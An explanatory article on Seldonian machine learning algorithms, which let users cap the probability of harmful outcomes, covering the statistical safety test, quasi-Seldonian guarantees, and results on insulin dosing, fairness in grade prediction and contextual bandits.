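# Specifying harmful outcomes rather than harmful actions: Seldonian safety guarantees and their limits

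## What does it mean to specify harmful outcomes instead of harmful actions?

A Seldonian algorithm is a machine learning algorithm that lets its user set a limit on an undesirable result and choose the largest acceptable chance of getting a solution that breaks that limit. The user does not have to know what would cause the result. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) presented the idea with several test cases, including an insulin dose calculator that illustrates the problem well.

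People with type 1 diabetes make too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, and many of them inject some before each meal. A dose calculator, inside an insulin pump or on a phone, works out how much. The simple one in the study adds two terms:

dose = (current blood sugar − target blood sugar) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

Somebody has to choose CF (the correction factor) and CR (the carbohydrate-to-insulin ratio) for each patient. If a meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate, the second term is 6 units of insulin when CR is 10 and about 7 when CR is 8.5. Even this small difference mattered for the simulated adult used in most of the tests. A CR of 10 was close to ideal, while 8.5 brought frequent hypoglycaemia, blood sugar so low that it can cause confusion, coma and even death.

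A doctor can tell from a day's record of blood sugar whether it fell too low, but can't say beforehand which settings will make it fall too low in a particular patient. Thomas and colleagues could chart which settings do this only because they had a simulator, and each chart took 44,000 simulations. A real patient provides one record a day, meals vary in size and timing, and blood sugar varies much more from day to day than between two plausible settings.

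A learning algorithm takes data and returns a solution. In decision problems, the solution is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the insulin case, an action is a dose, and the formula with its two numbers filled in is a policy. The objective is the score the algorithm is designed to maximize, here a measure of how close blood sugar stays to its target through the day. The outcome is what happens to the patient when the policy is used. The data come from the baseline policy, the one already in use.

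Thomas and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a robot controlled by a neural network. A learning algorithm adjusts the network's many numerical weights until the robot does its job well. The user also wants the robot not to injure people, and has broadly three options: penalize injuries in the objective, forbid certain actions, or put a limit on the outcome itself. These options differ mostly in what the user has to know.

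### Penalising the harm

A penalty lowers the algorithm's score whenever the harm occurs, so the algorithm maximises performance minus λ (lambda) times the amount of harm. The weight λ determines how much performance the algorithm will give up to reduce harm. The user has to choose λ, which has no natural unit.

Thomas and colleagues show the difficulty on a small invented hiring problem. They simulated 1,000 job applicants from two groups and fitted a straight line that predicts aptitude from résumé quality. The line overrated one group on average and underrated the other, and this gap was the harm. To bring the average gap down to 0.1, on an aptitude scale that runs roughly from −3 to 3, λ had to be about 4.9. That value would be hard to guess, and the researchers found it because they had invented the population and could draw as many samples from it as they liked. *On Ensuring that Intelligent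 Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the same work, explains that half the right weight leaves a gap well above 0.1, while double the right weight makes the predictions needlessly inaccurate. Unlike λ, the figure 0.1 means something to the user before any analysis, because it is in the units of the predictions.

Sometimes no penalty weight gives the solution to the constrained problem. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5. Suppose we replace the limit with a penalty and minimise cos x + c sin x. For any c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and the limit is broken. For any c above 1, it is at x = 0, which satisfies the limit but makes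 cos x larger than necessary. At c = 1 the two endpoints tie, so no value of c gives π/6. This can happen whenever the trade-off curve between objective and harm is non-convex, and in deep learning one usually cannot rule that out.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that penalties weaken accountability. An outsider can check a stated limit and see when someone loosens it. Lowering a penalty weight also loosens the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. They still think a penalty may be the better tool for a mild preference or a quantity with no clear threshold.

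A more basic problem remains however large the weight is. The algorithm has only an estimate of the harm a policy causes, based on a finite amount of data. Suppose a setting causes harm on one day in twenty, and the algorithm has ten days of records for it. The chance that all ten days are free of harm is 0.95 to the tenth power, about 60 per cent. If they are, the estimated penalty is zero for every λ. The problem is worse when the algorithm compares many settings, because it picks the one with the highest estimated score, and a harmful setting's score is too high when its recorded days happen to be free of harm.

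The robot's user is in the same position. The best network under the penalised objective may well never injure anyone, but with finite data most learning algorithms are not guaranteed to find it, and the network they return may injure somebody. In the insulin simulation, a conventional algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar.

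### Forbidding the action

An action restriction blocks specified actions or states in advance, regardless of what they would cause. The robot's user might cap its speed or keep it out of rooms with people in them. As Thomas and colleagues acknowledge, such rules can work very well when the user understands how injuries happen. Engineers have long built controllers that keep a system out of a predefined set of unsafe states.

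To restrict the algorithm to a predefined set of safe networks, the user would need to know which weights lead to injury, and nobody can tell that by inspecting a neural network. Earlier learning methods designed to keep policies within a safe set, including one by Thomas, took the set as given and didn't include a way to obtain it.

The cause of a harmful outcome can be hard to find even in the hiring problem, where the solution consists of only two numbers. Ordinary line fitting produced an average gap of 0.67 between the groups. Thomas and colleagues rule out several common explanations: the groups were of equal size, the data contained no bias, a straight line was the right shape, even infinite data would not have changed the gap, and the algorithm never saw which group a new applicant belonged to. The gap came from the objective. The line with the smallest squared error tends to overrate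 people of low aptitude and underrate people of high aptitude, so it favours whichever group has the lower average. Forbidding the algorithm to look at group membership, which is probably the first restriction a user would think of, would have changed nothing.

Shields, the current form of this approach in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), have the same requirement. A shield stops the learning system from taking unsafe actions. To build one, the designer needs to know how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, at least where safety is at stake. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that most shielding methods assume these probabilities are known, and calls this a strong assumption. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) adds that the assumption seldom holds in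 practice. Its method uses recorded transitions to estimate a range for each probability that contains the true value with high confidence, then allows only behaviour that stays safe under the worst values in those ranges.

That remedy makes the approaches slightly less distinct. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues start from a statement of what must not happen and use data to determine what to block, so their user does not have to name the dangerous actions. Their method still needs knowledge of what actions cause, which it gets from samples of their effects. In return, a shield constrains every action both during and after learning.

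The insulin study also included a restriction on actions. The researchers supposed that a doctor had limited CR to between 8.5 and 11 and CF to between 10 and 15, a small part of the ranges they considered reasonable (5 to 50 for CR and 1 to 31 for CF). Some settings within the doctor's limits still caused frequent low blood sugar, which shows that a sensible-looking restriction can allow dangerous settings. This isn't evidence about doctors, because the researchers chose the limits themselves, partly because limits that were already right would have left little to tune.

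### Limiting the outcome

In an outcome specification, the user says which results are unacceptable and leaves open which actions cause them. For the robot, the user could mark the logged or simulated runs in which somebody got hurt. In the simplest version, each marked run counts as −1 and every other run as 0. The user then says how much harm is tolerable, for example no more than under the baseline policy, and how small the chance of a wrong answer must be. In UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Thomas gives the insulin version without mentioning CR or CF: "don't make changes that would increase the frequency of hypoglycemia."

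A model can satisfy a limit on its training data and break it on new data, as Ramirez and colleagues concede even though they argue for constraints throughout. In the example with ten lucky days, a rule of "no harm in the records" would have allowed the bad setting, just as the penalty did. A Seldonian algorithm adds a statistical check. It returns a new solution only when the data give enough confidence that the limit really holds, and otherwise it reports No Solution Found.

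The user needs to recognise the harm, and the rest has to come from the data. Recognising harm is harder than it sounds. A doctor has to decide, for example, whether to count the minutes blood glucose spends below 70 milligrams per decilitre or weight each low by its depth, and whether a slight rise in mild lows is acceptable if dangerous highs become much rarer. Thomas and colleagues leave such decisions to the practitioner. Unlike the choice of λ, these are at least medical questions, which doctors can debate with each other.

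The three approaches can be combined, as they were in the insulin study. Its objective penalized a deviation below the target twice as heavily as an equal one above it, the doctor's range restricted the available actions, and the limit on low blood sugar applied in addition to both.

### Where the framework came from, and what its authors claim for it

The Seldonian framework grew out of work on online advertising. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), a later proposal with a related aim, traces it to a 2015 method by Philip Thomas and others for improving a policy with high confidence. That method could guard only against a fall in the policy's ordinary performance, such as fewer clicks on advertisements. The Seldonian framework extended it by letting the user define what counts as a bad outcome. Thomas, Bruno Castro da Silva, Andrew Barto and Emma Brunskill described the framework in the 2017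 preprint, and Stephen Giguere and Yuriy Brun joined them for the version published in *Science* in November 2019. Researchers still build on it, including to train language models, as in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025).

The name "Seldonian" comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Asimov's robots obey laws that forbid them to harm a human being. UMass Amherst reports Thomas's view that these laws fail because a robot that must be certain it will never hurt anyone cannot do anything. Seldon reasons in probabilities instead, and the framework likewise guarantees its users that the chance of failure is small, not that it is zero.

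The framework's main stated aim is to move the burden of preventing harm from the user of a learning algorithm to its designer. Usually, the user must build every safeguard into the objective or the set of allowed solutions. That user might be a doctor, a businessperson fitting a line in Excel or, in an example from Thomas and colleagues, a child with a Lego robotics kit. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language account by the same group, argues that when a system misbehaves, one should ask how its designers could have let the user prevent it, not what the user did wrong. Under the framework, the designer must produce an algorithm that respects the limit for a whole class of possible harms, without knowing which of them a user will name. Thomas and colleagues admit that this makes the designer's job harder, but they argue that designers know statistics and most users do not. That seems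 right, though the user still has to define the harm.

The researchers call their algorithms a proof of principle, and Stanford News (2019) reported that the group was not ready to try the insulin algorithm on real people. Both the preprint and the *Science* paper disclaim any attempt to give machines morality or human-like values. UMass Amherst uses the word "obedient" for the goal. The algorithm follows a limit because a person has set it, and does not evaluate whether the limit is a good one.

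The framework also does not prevent harms that the user never considered. In a mild example from the insulin simulation, time spent with high blood sugar often increased. The researchers explained that they had told the algorithm to limit low blood sugar but not high blood sugar.

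## How does a Seldonian algorithm work, and what exactly does it promise?

An ordinary learning algorithm looks for the solution with the highest objective score. The Seldonian framework sets a goal for the designer instead, who is looking for an algorithm. Thomas and colleagues call it a Seldonian optimization problem:

maximise f(a) over all algorithms a in 𝒜,

subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

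The symbols have these meanings:

- D is the whole data set that goes into the algorithm, not a single record.
- a is a learning algorithm, and a(D) is the solution it returns, from the set Θ (theta) of possible solutions.
- 𝒜 is the set of algorithms the designer considers.
- f(a) measures how useful the algorithm is, for example how accurate its solutions tend to be.
- gᵢ is the constraint function for the i-th kind of harm, and there are n kinds. It gives each solution a number, and the solution is acceptable if that number is zero or less. If the user will accept harm in at most 5 per cent of cases, g is the solution's true harm rate minus 0.05.
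- δᵢ is the failure probability, the largest acceptable chance that the algorithm returns a solution with gᵢ above zero.

The data D are the only source of randomness in the condition. If the algorithm uses random numbers, UMass Amherst counts those as part of D. Each solution has a fixed g, though nobody knows its value, so it either respects the limit or breaks it. Which solution the algorithm returns depends on chance, because the data do. Suppose 100 hospitals each collect data from the same kind of patients and run the algorithm with δ = 0.05. On average, no more than about five should get a solution that breaks the limit.

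Chance-constrained optimization, an older technique, uses an inequality that looks much the same. Its random quantity is the future situation in which the solution will be used, and most of its methods require the distribution of that quantity to be specified in advance.

Thomas and colleagues rejected two simpler conditions. The first required a solution that is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. But a fixed solution is either safe or not, so that probability is 0 or 1, and the condition amounts to "choose a safe solution", which doesn't help someone who can't tell which ones are safe. The second admitted every solution that looks safe on the data with confidence 1 − δ, and then took the best of those. This gives many solutions a chance to look safe by luck. If 20 solutions all break the limit and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of looking safe, at least one will look safe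 64 per cent of the time. In the worst case, the probability of choosing an unsafe solution is δ times the number of solutions, up to a maximum of 1. The condition therefore applies to the algorithm's final output, after all the searching and choosing.

The guarantee applies to each constraint separately, and each has its own δ. With ten constraints at δ = 0.05, the chance that the solution breaks at least one of them could be as high as 50 per cent. A user who wants all ten to hold with 95 per cent probability can combine them into a single constraint or give each a smaller δ.

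Finding the algorithm with the highest f is generally intractable, so Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian if it satisfies the constraints and is designed to achieve a high f, even if not the highest.

### From data to a candidate

There is no single Seldonian algorithm, as UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* points out, but the usual design has four steps:

1. Split the data into selection data and safety data. Thomas and colleagues used 20 per cent for selection and 80 per cent for safety when fitting lines.
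2. Candidate selection: use the selection data to choose one promising solution.
3. Safety test: use the safety data to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's g, one that is too low with probability at most δ.
4. If the bound is zero or less, return the candidate. Otherwise return No Solution Found (NSF).

Candidate selection looks for the solution that scores best on the selection data among those likely to pass the safety test. If it considered only the score, it would often choose an unsafe solution, which would fail the test, and the user would keep getting NSF. The designer knows the formula for the test, so the algorithm can predict a solution's result. It takes the solution's average harm on the selection data and adds the margin of error that the test will have, given the number of cases in the safety data.

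These forecasts tend to be too optimistic, because a search through many solutions favours those that happened to do well on the selection data. Thomas and colleagues doubled the margin in the forecast to correct for this. Suppose a candidate harms 3.6 per cent of the selection cases, the limit is 5 per cent and the test will have a margin of 1 percentage point. The plain forecast is 4.6 per cent, so the candidate would be expected to pass. With the margin doubled, the forecast is 5.6 per cent, so the search looks for a safer candidate.

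UMass Amherst calls the doubling a hack. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* introduces HC-RLHF, a method for training language models that inflates the margin by factors the researchers found by experiment. The formal guarantee doesn't depend on these improvised parts. If the forecast is poor, the user gets NSF more often, or a solution that scores worse than it could have. Even if the objective contains a penalty with a badly chosen weight λ, the solution still has to pass the safety test.

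All this holds only if the safety data play no part in choosing the candidate. For a solution chosen beforehand, the safety cases are a fair sample of what it does. If the algorithm picks a solution because it did little harm in those cases, it will tend to do more harm in general than it did in them. As with the 20 unsafe solutions, the more solutions the algorithm tries on the same cases, the more likely one is to look safe by luck. Splitting the data prevents this because the algorithm tests only one solution on the safety data, and only once.

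How to split the data between candidate selection and the safety test is an open question. Too little data for selection produces a poor candidate, and too little for the safety test makes the margin so wide that even a good candidate fails.

### The safety test

The test needs an upper bound on the true average harm that is seldom too low. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, supplies one. Take m independent measurements, each somewhere in a range of width b. The inequality says that their average falls short of the true mean by t or more with probability at most

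exp(−2mt² / b²).

Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin:

t = b × √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

The upper bound U is the observed average plus t. The calculation works for any distribution, as long as the measurements are independent and stay within the range.

As an example, suppose each case counts as 1 if there was harm and 0 if there wasn't, so b is 1. The limit is 5 per cent, δ is 0.05, and there are 1,000 held-out cases. Then ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, and the margin is the square root of 3.0/2,000, or about 3.9 percentage points.

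If 10 of the 1,000 cases involve harm, the observed rate is 1 per cent and the upper bound is 4.9 per cent, so the candidate passes. If 20 cases do, the bound is 5.9 per cent and the result is NSF, even though the observed rate is less than half the limit. A candidate can pass with at most 11 cases of harm.

Even if the safety data show no harm, there may be too few cases to pass the safety test, because the margin alone must be below the limit. That takes 600 cases in the safety data, or 750 altogether if the safety data are 80 per cent of the total.

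Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the number of cases needed from 600 to only about 1,400. A stricter limit requires many more, because the number of cases grows with the square of the factor of reduction. Going from 5 per cent to 1 per cent raises the 600 to about 15,000, which is a serious obstacle for very rare harms.

In prediction problems, the algorithm can test the candidate directly on the held-out records. If the solution is a policy, the records show only what happened under the baseline policy, so the algorithm has to estimate the new policy's harm by importance weighting, which reweights the recorded outcomes. In both cases the records must come from the same conditions in which people will use the solution.

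The proof of the guarantee is short. The algorithm fails only if it returns a candidate whose true g is above zero, since returning NSF counts as respecting the limit. It returns a candidate only when the upper bound on g is zero or less. In every failure, then, the bound is lower than the true value, and by Hoeffding's inequality this happens with probability at most δ. The argument works for any candidate because the algorithm chooses it without using the safety data. According to the home page of the Seldonian Toolkit, a software package for building such algorithms, researchers have also produced machine-checked proofs of guarantees of this kind.

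### Student's t-test and quasi-Seldonian algorithms

Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every distribution within the range, including the worst, so its margin is usually much wider than it needs to be. A candidate that truly harms just over 5 per cent of cases would pass only if it harmed 11 or fewer in a sample of 1,000. The chance of that is below one in a billion, even though the user has accepted a 5 per cent chance of letting it through.

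Student's t-test, which researchers in many sciences use routinely, takes the margin from how much the measurements actually vary:

U = average + t* × s / √m.

Here s is the standard deviation of the measurements, and t* is a number from a standard table, about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and a large sample. When harm is rare, most measurements are 0, s is small, and so is the margin. With 1,000 held-out cases and a limit of 5 per cent, the two methods compare as follows:

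| Harmful cases in 1,000 | Upper bound, Hoeffding | Result | Upper bound, t-test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87% | pass | 0.00% | pass |
| 10 | 4.87% | pass | 1.52% | pass |
| 20 | 5.87% | NSF | 2.73% | pass |
| 30 | 6.87% | NSF | 3.89% | pass |
| 40 | 7.87% | NSF | 5.02% | NSF |

Thomas and colleagues tested both versions on an invented hiring problem, with a limit of 0.1 on the average gap and δ = 0.05. The version with Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 applicants before it returned a solution more often than not, and it never returned one that broke the limit. The t-test version needed about 10,000, and it returned a solution that broke the limit less than 5 per cent of the time.

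The t-test is exact only if the average of the measurements follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. By the central limit theorem, this is nearly true for large samples, but it is rarely exactly true. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee depends on a reasonable but false assumption like this one. The limit of δ on its failure probability is then only approximate.

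The approximation's accuracy depends on the data. With 1,000 cases, a candidate that harms just over 5 per cent of them passes the t-test about 6 per cent of the time, which few users would mind. With ten cases, the approximation can be badly wrong. If none of the ten involves harm, s is zero, so the margin is zero and the candidate passes. A candidate that harms 6 per cent of cases has a 54 per cent chance of getting ten harmless ones, so the true failure probability is more than ten times the stated δ. A test using Hoeffding's inequality would have required 600 cases.

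Thomas and colleagues defend the t-test by pointing out that high-risk medical research relies on it too. This defence is fair when there are plenty of cases and harm isn't very rare. They also ask designers to state their assumptions, because users may not know there are any. And they warn against calling a quasi-Seldonian algorithm Seldonian by declaring that it applies only where averages are exactly normal, when its real uses won't meet that condition.

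Later work has been looser about this. HC-RLHF has a theorem that the failure probability is at most δ, but it assumes normally distributed averages, so the t-test version is quasi-Seldonian by the 2019 standard. The same paper describes a version with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only bounded measurements. *Beyond Prediction*, by Weber, Metevier and colleagues, likewise lets the user choose between the t-test and Hoeffding's inequality. Thomas and colleagues suggest the empirical Bernstein bound as an intermediate option, which accounts for the observed variation without assuming a normal distribution.

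### From a user's formula to a bound

The user can define g most easily by labeling harmful outcomes, as with the robot's runs. In UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics*, the label is 1 for an undesirable outcome and 0 otherwise, and the user sets a limit p on the probability of an undesirable outcome. Each label minus p is one measurement of g, and the safety test can use the average of these measurements directly.

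The user can also subtract the label that the current solution would have received in the same case, so that the limit becomes "no more harm than now". This limit needs more data because each measurement now lies between −1 and 1, so b is 2 and Hoeffding's margin doubles. If the current solution harms 5 per cent of cases, even a candidate that removed all harm would need about 2,400 held-out cases to pass.

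Some limits concern a difference between groups. For the hiring problem, Thomas and colleagues paired each applicant from one group with an applicant from the other and subtracted one's prediction error from the other's. The average of these differences estimates the gap between the groups. Because the gap could go in either direction, they tested both directions and assigned half of δ to each test.

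Other quantities are not averages of one measurement per case. One common fairness rule limits the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and a ratio of two estimates does not, on average, equal the true ratio. For these quantities, UMass Amherst credits Stephen Giguere with a method in which the user types a formula and the software bounds its parts. *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that lets users define fairness themselves, and proves that the algorithm returns an unfair solution with at most the chosen probability.

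Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, in *Seldonian Toolkit*, give the example of a lender who wants to approve men and women at similar rates. The user enters

abs((PR | [Male]) − (PR | [Female])) − 0.15 ≤ 0,

where PR is the positive rate, the share of people the model approves. The software breaks the formula into a tree, with the two approval rates at the bottom and the whole expression at the top. It then works upwards.

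Suppose the candidate approves 55 per cent of the men in the safety data and 48 per cent of the women, and that each rate has a margin of 3 points either way. The men's true rate then lies between 52 and 58 per cent, and the women's between 45 and 51. The difference is at least 1 point (52 − 51) and at most 13 (58 − 45). Both ends are positive, so taking the absolute value changes nothing. Subtracting 15 points leaves a range from −14 to −2. The upper end is below zero, so the candidate passes.

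The bound on g is valid whenever both ranges contain the true rates, so both must do so at once with probability 1 − δ. One way to achieve this is to divide δ equally among the four ends of the ranges. With δ = 0.05 and Hoeffding's inequality, margins of 3 points then require about 2,400 people in each group. The method is also cautious, since it assumes that both errors go in the unfavourable direction at once, but it lets users write almost any formula. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview* lists ordinary arithmetic, minimum, maximum, absolute value and exponentials among the permitted operations. Users can also restrict a quantity to a subgroup, such as the false positive rate among women of one racial group.

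### What δ covers

The worked example uses 5 per cent for two different quantities. The limit inside g is the share of cases in which the user will tolerate harm, and δ is the chance that the algorithm returns a solution that exceeds that limit. *Conformal Policy Control* gives "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%" as a typical Seldonian constraint. That 5 per cent is the limit inside g, so the user still has to choose δ separately.

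δ is therefore not the rate of harm per use. A solution that harms 4 per cent of cases is acceptable under a 5 per cent limit, and 10,000 uses of it will bring about 400 harms. A user who finds this too many has to lower the limit. Lowering δ would only make it less likely that the true rate is above 5 per cent.

The value of δ does not limit the size of a failure either. A solution that harms 6 per cent of cases and one that harms 60 per cent each count as one failure. In practice, the test is far less likely to pass the second, because it would have to look harmless in hundreds of cases.

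Across all runs, including those that end in NSF, δ limits how often the algorithm returns a bad solution. It is not the chance that a solution already in hand is bad. Suppose 96 of the 100 hospitals get NSF and four get a solution, and all four solutions break the limit. The algorithm has failed in 4 per cent of runs, within its δ of 5 per cent, yet every solution it returned was harmful. This can happen when nearly all the attractive candidates are harmful and the few that pass do so by luck. Users of an algorithm that rarely returns a solution should be more suspicious of those it does return than δ alone would suggest.

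The constraint function usually limits an average. In HC-RLHF, g is the average harmfulness score that a separate model assigns to a language model's responses, minus a tolerance. When the tolerance is zero, a response counts as harmful if its score is above zero. Nine responses with a score of −2 and one with a score of 10 average −0.8, so a model that answers like this satisfies the constraint even though one response in ten is very harmful. An average can also hide harm concentrated in one group, since an overall harm rate of 5 per cent is compatible with a rate of 20 per cent in a quarter of the population and none in the rest.

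The user can reduce both problems. Counting each severe outcome as 1 and everything else as 0 stops mild outcomes from offsetting severe ones, and a separate constraint for each group protects that group if it is large enough to provide the data needed. The method from Weber and colleagues also lets the user limit the median, the variance or the average of the worst outcomes. None of these measures rules out harm in an individual case.

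### What No Solution Found means

For the guarantee to work, NSF has to count as an acceptable answer, so Thomas and colleagues add it to the set of solutions and define g(NSF) to be zero or less. Without a rule like this, there might be no Seldonian algorithm for a problem with little data, since the algorithm would have to return a solution without enough evidence that it was acceptable.

The rule makes sense if there is a safe baseline to go back to, such as a doctor's existing insulin settings. Keeping the baseline automatically satisfies a limit of "no more harm than now", but it may not satisfy a fixed limit. If the current policy harms 8 per cent of cases and the limit is 5 per cent, returning NSF leaves that policy in place, and the run still counts as a success. Thomas and colleagues accept that their framework may not be viable when there is no baseline and somebody has to decide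 anyway.

An algorithm that always returned NSF would satisfy every constraint and be useless, so a low failure rate means little unless we also know how often the algorithm returns a solution. Weber and colleagues prove that their algorithm's probability of returning an acceptable solution approaches 1 as the data grows, provided that some acceptable solution isn't exactly on the limit and some mild technical conditions hold. UMass Amherst lists it as an open question whether the simple t-test algorithm has the same property.

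NSF means only that the evidence was insufficient, not that the candidate is dangerous. In the Hoeffding example, the algorithm returned NSF for the candidate with 20 harmful cases in 1,000, even though the best estimate of its harm rate was 2 per cent, well within the limit. With 1,700 cases and the same observed rate, the candidate would have passed. NSF also doesn't show that other solutions are unsafe, because the algorithm tested only one.

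Sometimes more data won't help, because the user has asked for something impossible. In the hiring problem, where the groups differ in average aptitude, no line can give both groups the same average prediction and be equally accurate on average for both. A user who demands both will get NSF with high probability, however many applicants there are. The simple algorithm doesn't give a reason, so the user can't tell an impossible request from a shortage of data. Collecting more data and trying again is reasonable, but the new attempt needs entirely new safety data, because a second test on the old cases would be another chance to pass by luck.

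## How well has it worked for predictions, one-step decisions and language models?

The hiring problem used invented applicants. To see whether the same kind of gap appears in real data, Thomas and colleagues used the records of 43,303 university students in Brazil to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters from nine entrance exam scores. Grades ranged from 0 to 4. UMass Amherst points out that a university could use such predictions to filter applications. A method that underrates women could then deny some of them a place.

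The researchers left out one student at a time, trained each method on all the others, and predicted the missing student's grade. They defined harm as the gap between the average prediction errors for men and women. The Seldonian algorithm had to keep this gap within 0.05 grade points with about 95 per cent probability. The probability is approximate because the algorithm used the t-test, which makes it quasi-Seldonian.

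| Method | Gap in average error (grade points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary line fitting | 0.28 |
| Neural network | 0.27 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.27 |
| Line fitting with a penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Line fitting with a penalty, λ = 1 | 0.04 |
| Seldonian | 0.03 |
| Seldonian with a penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Seldonian with a penalty, λ = 1 | 0.01 |

The first three methods overrated men and underrated women. The neural network and random forest can fit curves, but their gap was almost the same as the straight line's, so flexibility didn't help. The Seldonian versions all met the limit and never returned No Solution Found, though their squared error was slightly higher than the standard methods'. Their errors were more even between men and women. Thomas and colleagues warn that this result is commonly misread to mean that the predictions were more accurate for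 everyone.

A penalty alone also worked when λ was 1. The researchers argue that a user could not have known in advance to choose 1 rather than 0.1, and that the error bars suggest the gap exceeded 0.05 more often than the permitted 5 per cent of the time. The Seldonian algorithm was safe with either weight.

The study provides little evidence about how often the algorithm fails. Any two of its training sets had all but one student in common, so the 43,303 runs were close to a single run repeated. Measuring a failure rate requires many separate draws of data, which the researchers made in a second study of the same students.

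### Five definitions of fairness

The second study asked a yes-or-no question: will this student's average grade be at least 3.0? Thomas and colleagues applied five common definitions of fairness, one at a time, each with δ = 0.05:

- Demographic parity: the shares of men and women predicted to get high grades differ by at most 15 percentage points.
- Disparate impact: the lower of those two shares is at least 80 per cent of the higher.
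- Equal opportunity: the false negative rates differ by at most 20 points. A false negative is a student who gets high grades after a prediction of low ones.
- Predictive equality: the false positive rates differ by at most 20 points.
- Equalized odds: a limit of 35 points on the differences in both error rates taken together.

Fairness definitions can conflict even when they sound alike. If a model predicts high grades for 10 per cent of men and 7 per cent of women, the 3-percentage-point difference easily satisfies demographic parity, but the ratio of 0.7 breaks the disparate impact limit.

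The researchers ran 250 trials for each amount of training data. In each trial, they drew a training set at random, trained every method on it, and tested the results on a larger set of other students. None of the models used a student's sex when making a prediction. The comparison included ordinary classifiers and two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints. Fairlearn accepts a range of fairness rules and lets the user set how much violation to tolerate. Fairness Constraints targets disparate impact, but replaces it with a related quantity that is easier to optimise.

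Thomas and colleagues plotted the rates without listing them. With any amount of data, ordinary classifiers always returned a solution, which usually broke the limit. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints also always returned a solution, but each respected some of the definitions in some settings and broke others. The two Seldonian classifiers, one using Hoeffding's inequality and the other the t-test, broke the limit in fewer than 5 per cent of trials throughout. With little data, they often returned nothing, and some of their solutions were less accurate. With enough data, they consistently returned solutions about as accurate as the best alternatives.

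UMass Amherst writes that every non-Seldonian method showed "wildly unfair behavior" under at least one definition of fairness. That criticism is weaker than it sounds because neither rival was built for all five definitions. The version of Fairlearn in the study could enforce only two of them directly, so the researchers had it enforce equalized odds as a stand-in for the other three. It is more telling that, with small training sets, both rivals often returned solutions that were unfair even under the definitions they were built to enforce. They had no held-out test to catch a model that looked fair by luck.

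The group later repeated the study with newer software, running 50 trials for each amount of data and testing only the t-test version of the Seldonian algorithm (Seldonian ML, *Tutorial E*). The old version of Fairlearn had never reached the best accuracy, but the new one came close with almost any amount of data. It still broke the limits, and for disparate impact it did so with high probability at most sample sizes. The Seldonian algorithm was the only one that always stayed within the limits, but it needed the most data to return a solution and reach full accuracy. In the rerun, using Fairlearn meant losing the guarantee but almost no accuracy, so the choice is harder than it seemed from the 2019 results.

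Thomas and colleagues also suggest combining the two approaches by using Fairlearn inside a Seldonian algorithm. Fairlearn could supply candidates, and the safety test could reject the unfair ones. The guarantee would hold as long as Fairlearn was not given the safety data.

### Loans, reoffending and tutoring

A student's real grade becomes available whatever grade was predicted, but a lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. In this kind of problem, called a contextual bandit, the system receives data about a case, chooses one action, and gets feedback on that action alone. Metevier and colleagues built RobinHood, a Seldonian algorithm for contextual bandits that learns from a log of past decisions. They tested it on German credit records, on data about reoffending released by the news organisation ProPublica, and on a tutoring experiment of their own.

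The tutoring experiment taught people a made-up arithmetic operation, A$B, in which A is divided by 10, rounded up, and multiplied by B, so 16$4 is 8. One tutorial explained the operation with code and worked examples, and another explained it confusingly, with fewer examples. A third gave men the straightforward definition and women a wrong one. Everybody then answered ten questions. The full data set included 1,403 women and 1,178 men, and the researchers reweighted the records to imitate a population that was 80 per cent male.

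The reweighting makes the problem harder for an algorithm that only maximises the average score. Suppose the sexist tutorial gets men 9 points out of 10 and women 2, while a decent tutorial gets everyone 7. The sexist tutorial averages 5.5 with equal numbers of men and women, but with 80 per cent men it averages 7.6 and the algorithm chooses it. A limit on the difference between the groups' average scores rules it out in both cases.

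In all three applications, RobinHood found fair policies that performed about as well as those of other bandit algorithms. The guarantee mattered less in one loan test, which allowed the approval rates for men and women to differ by up to 23 percentage points. This limit is loose, since approving 60 per cent of men and 37 per cent of women would just meet it. The results were averaged over 50 trials with up to 400 training records. As the training data grew, the algorithms without a safety test soon returned policies that also met the limit, because the most profitable policies happened to be fair, and RobinHood's earnings gradually caught up with theirs. A lender could not have known this beforehand, but here the main effect of the safety test was to reduce performance somewhat when data were scarce.

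Some definitions of fairness are also harder to check for loans than for grades. Equal opportunity depends on how often people who would have repaid are refused a loan, and a bank never finds out who they are. The worked examples for RobinHood assume the bank has unbiased estimates of such rates. Demographic parity avoids the problem because it depends only on the bank's own decisions.

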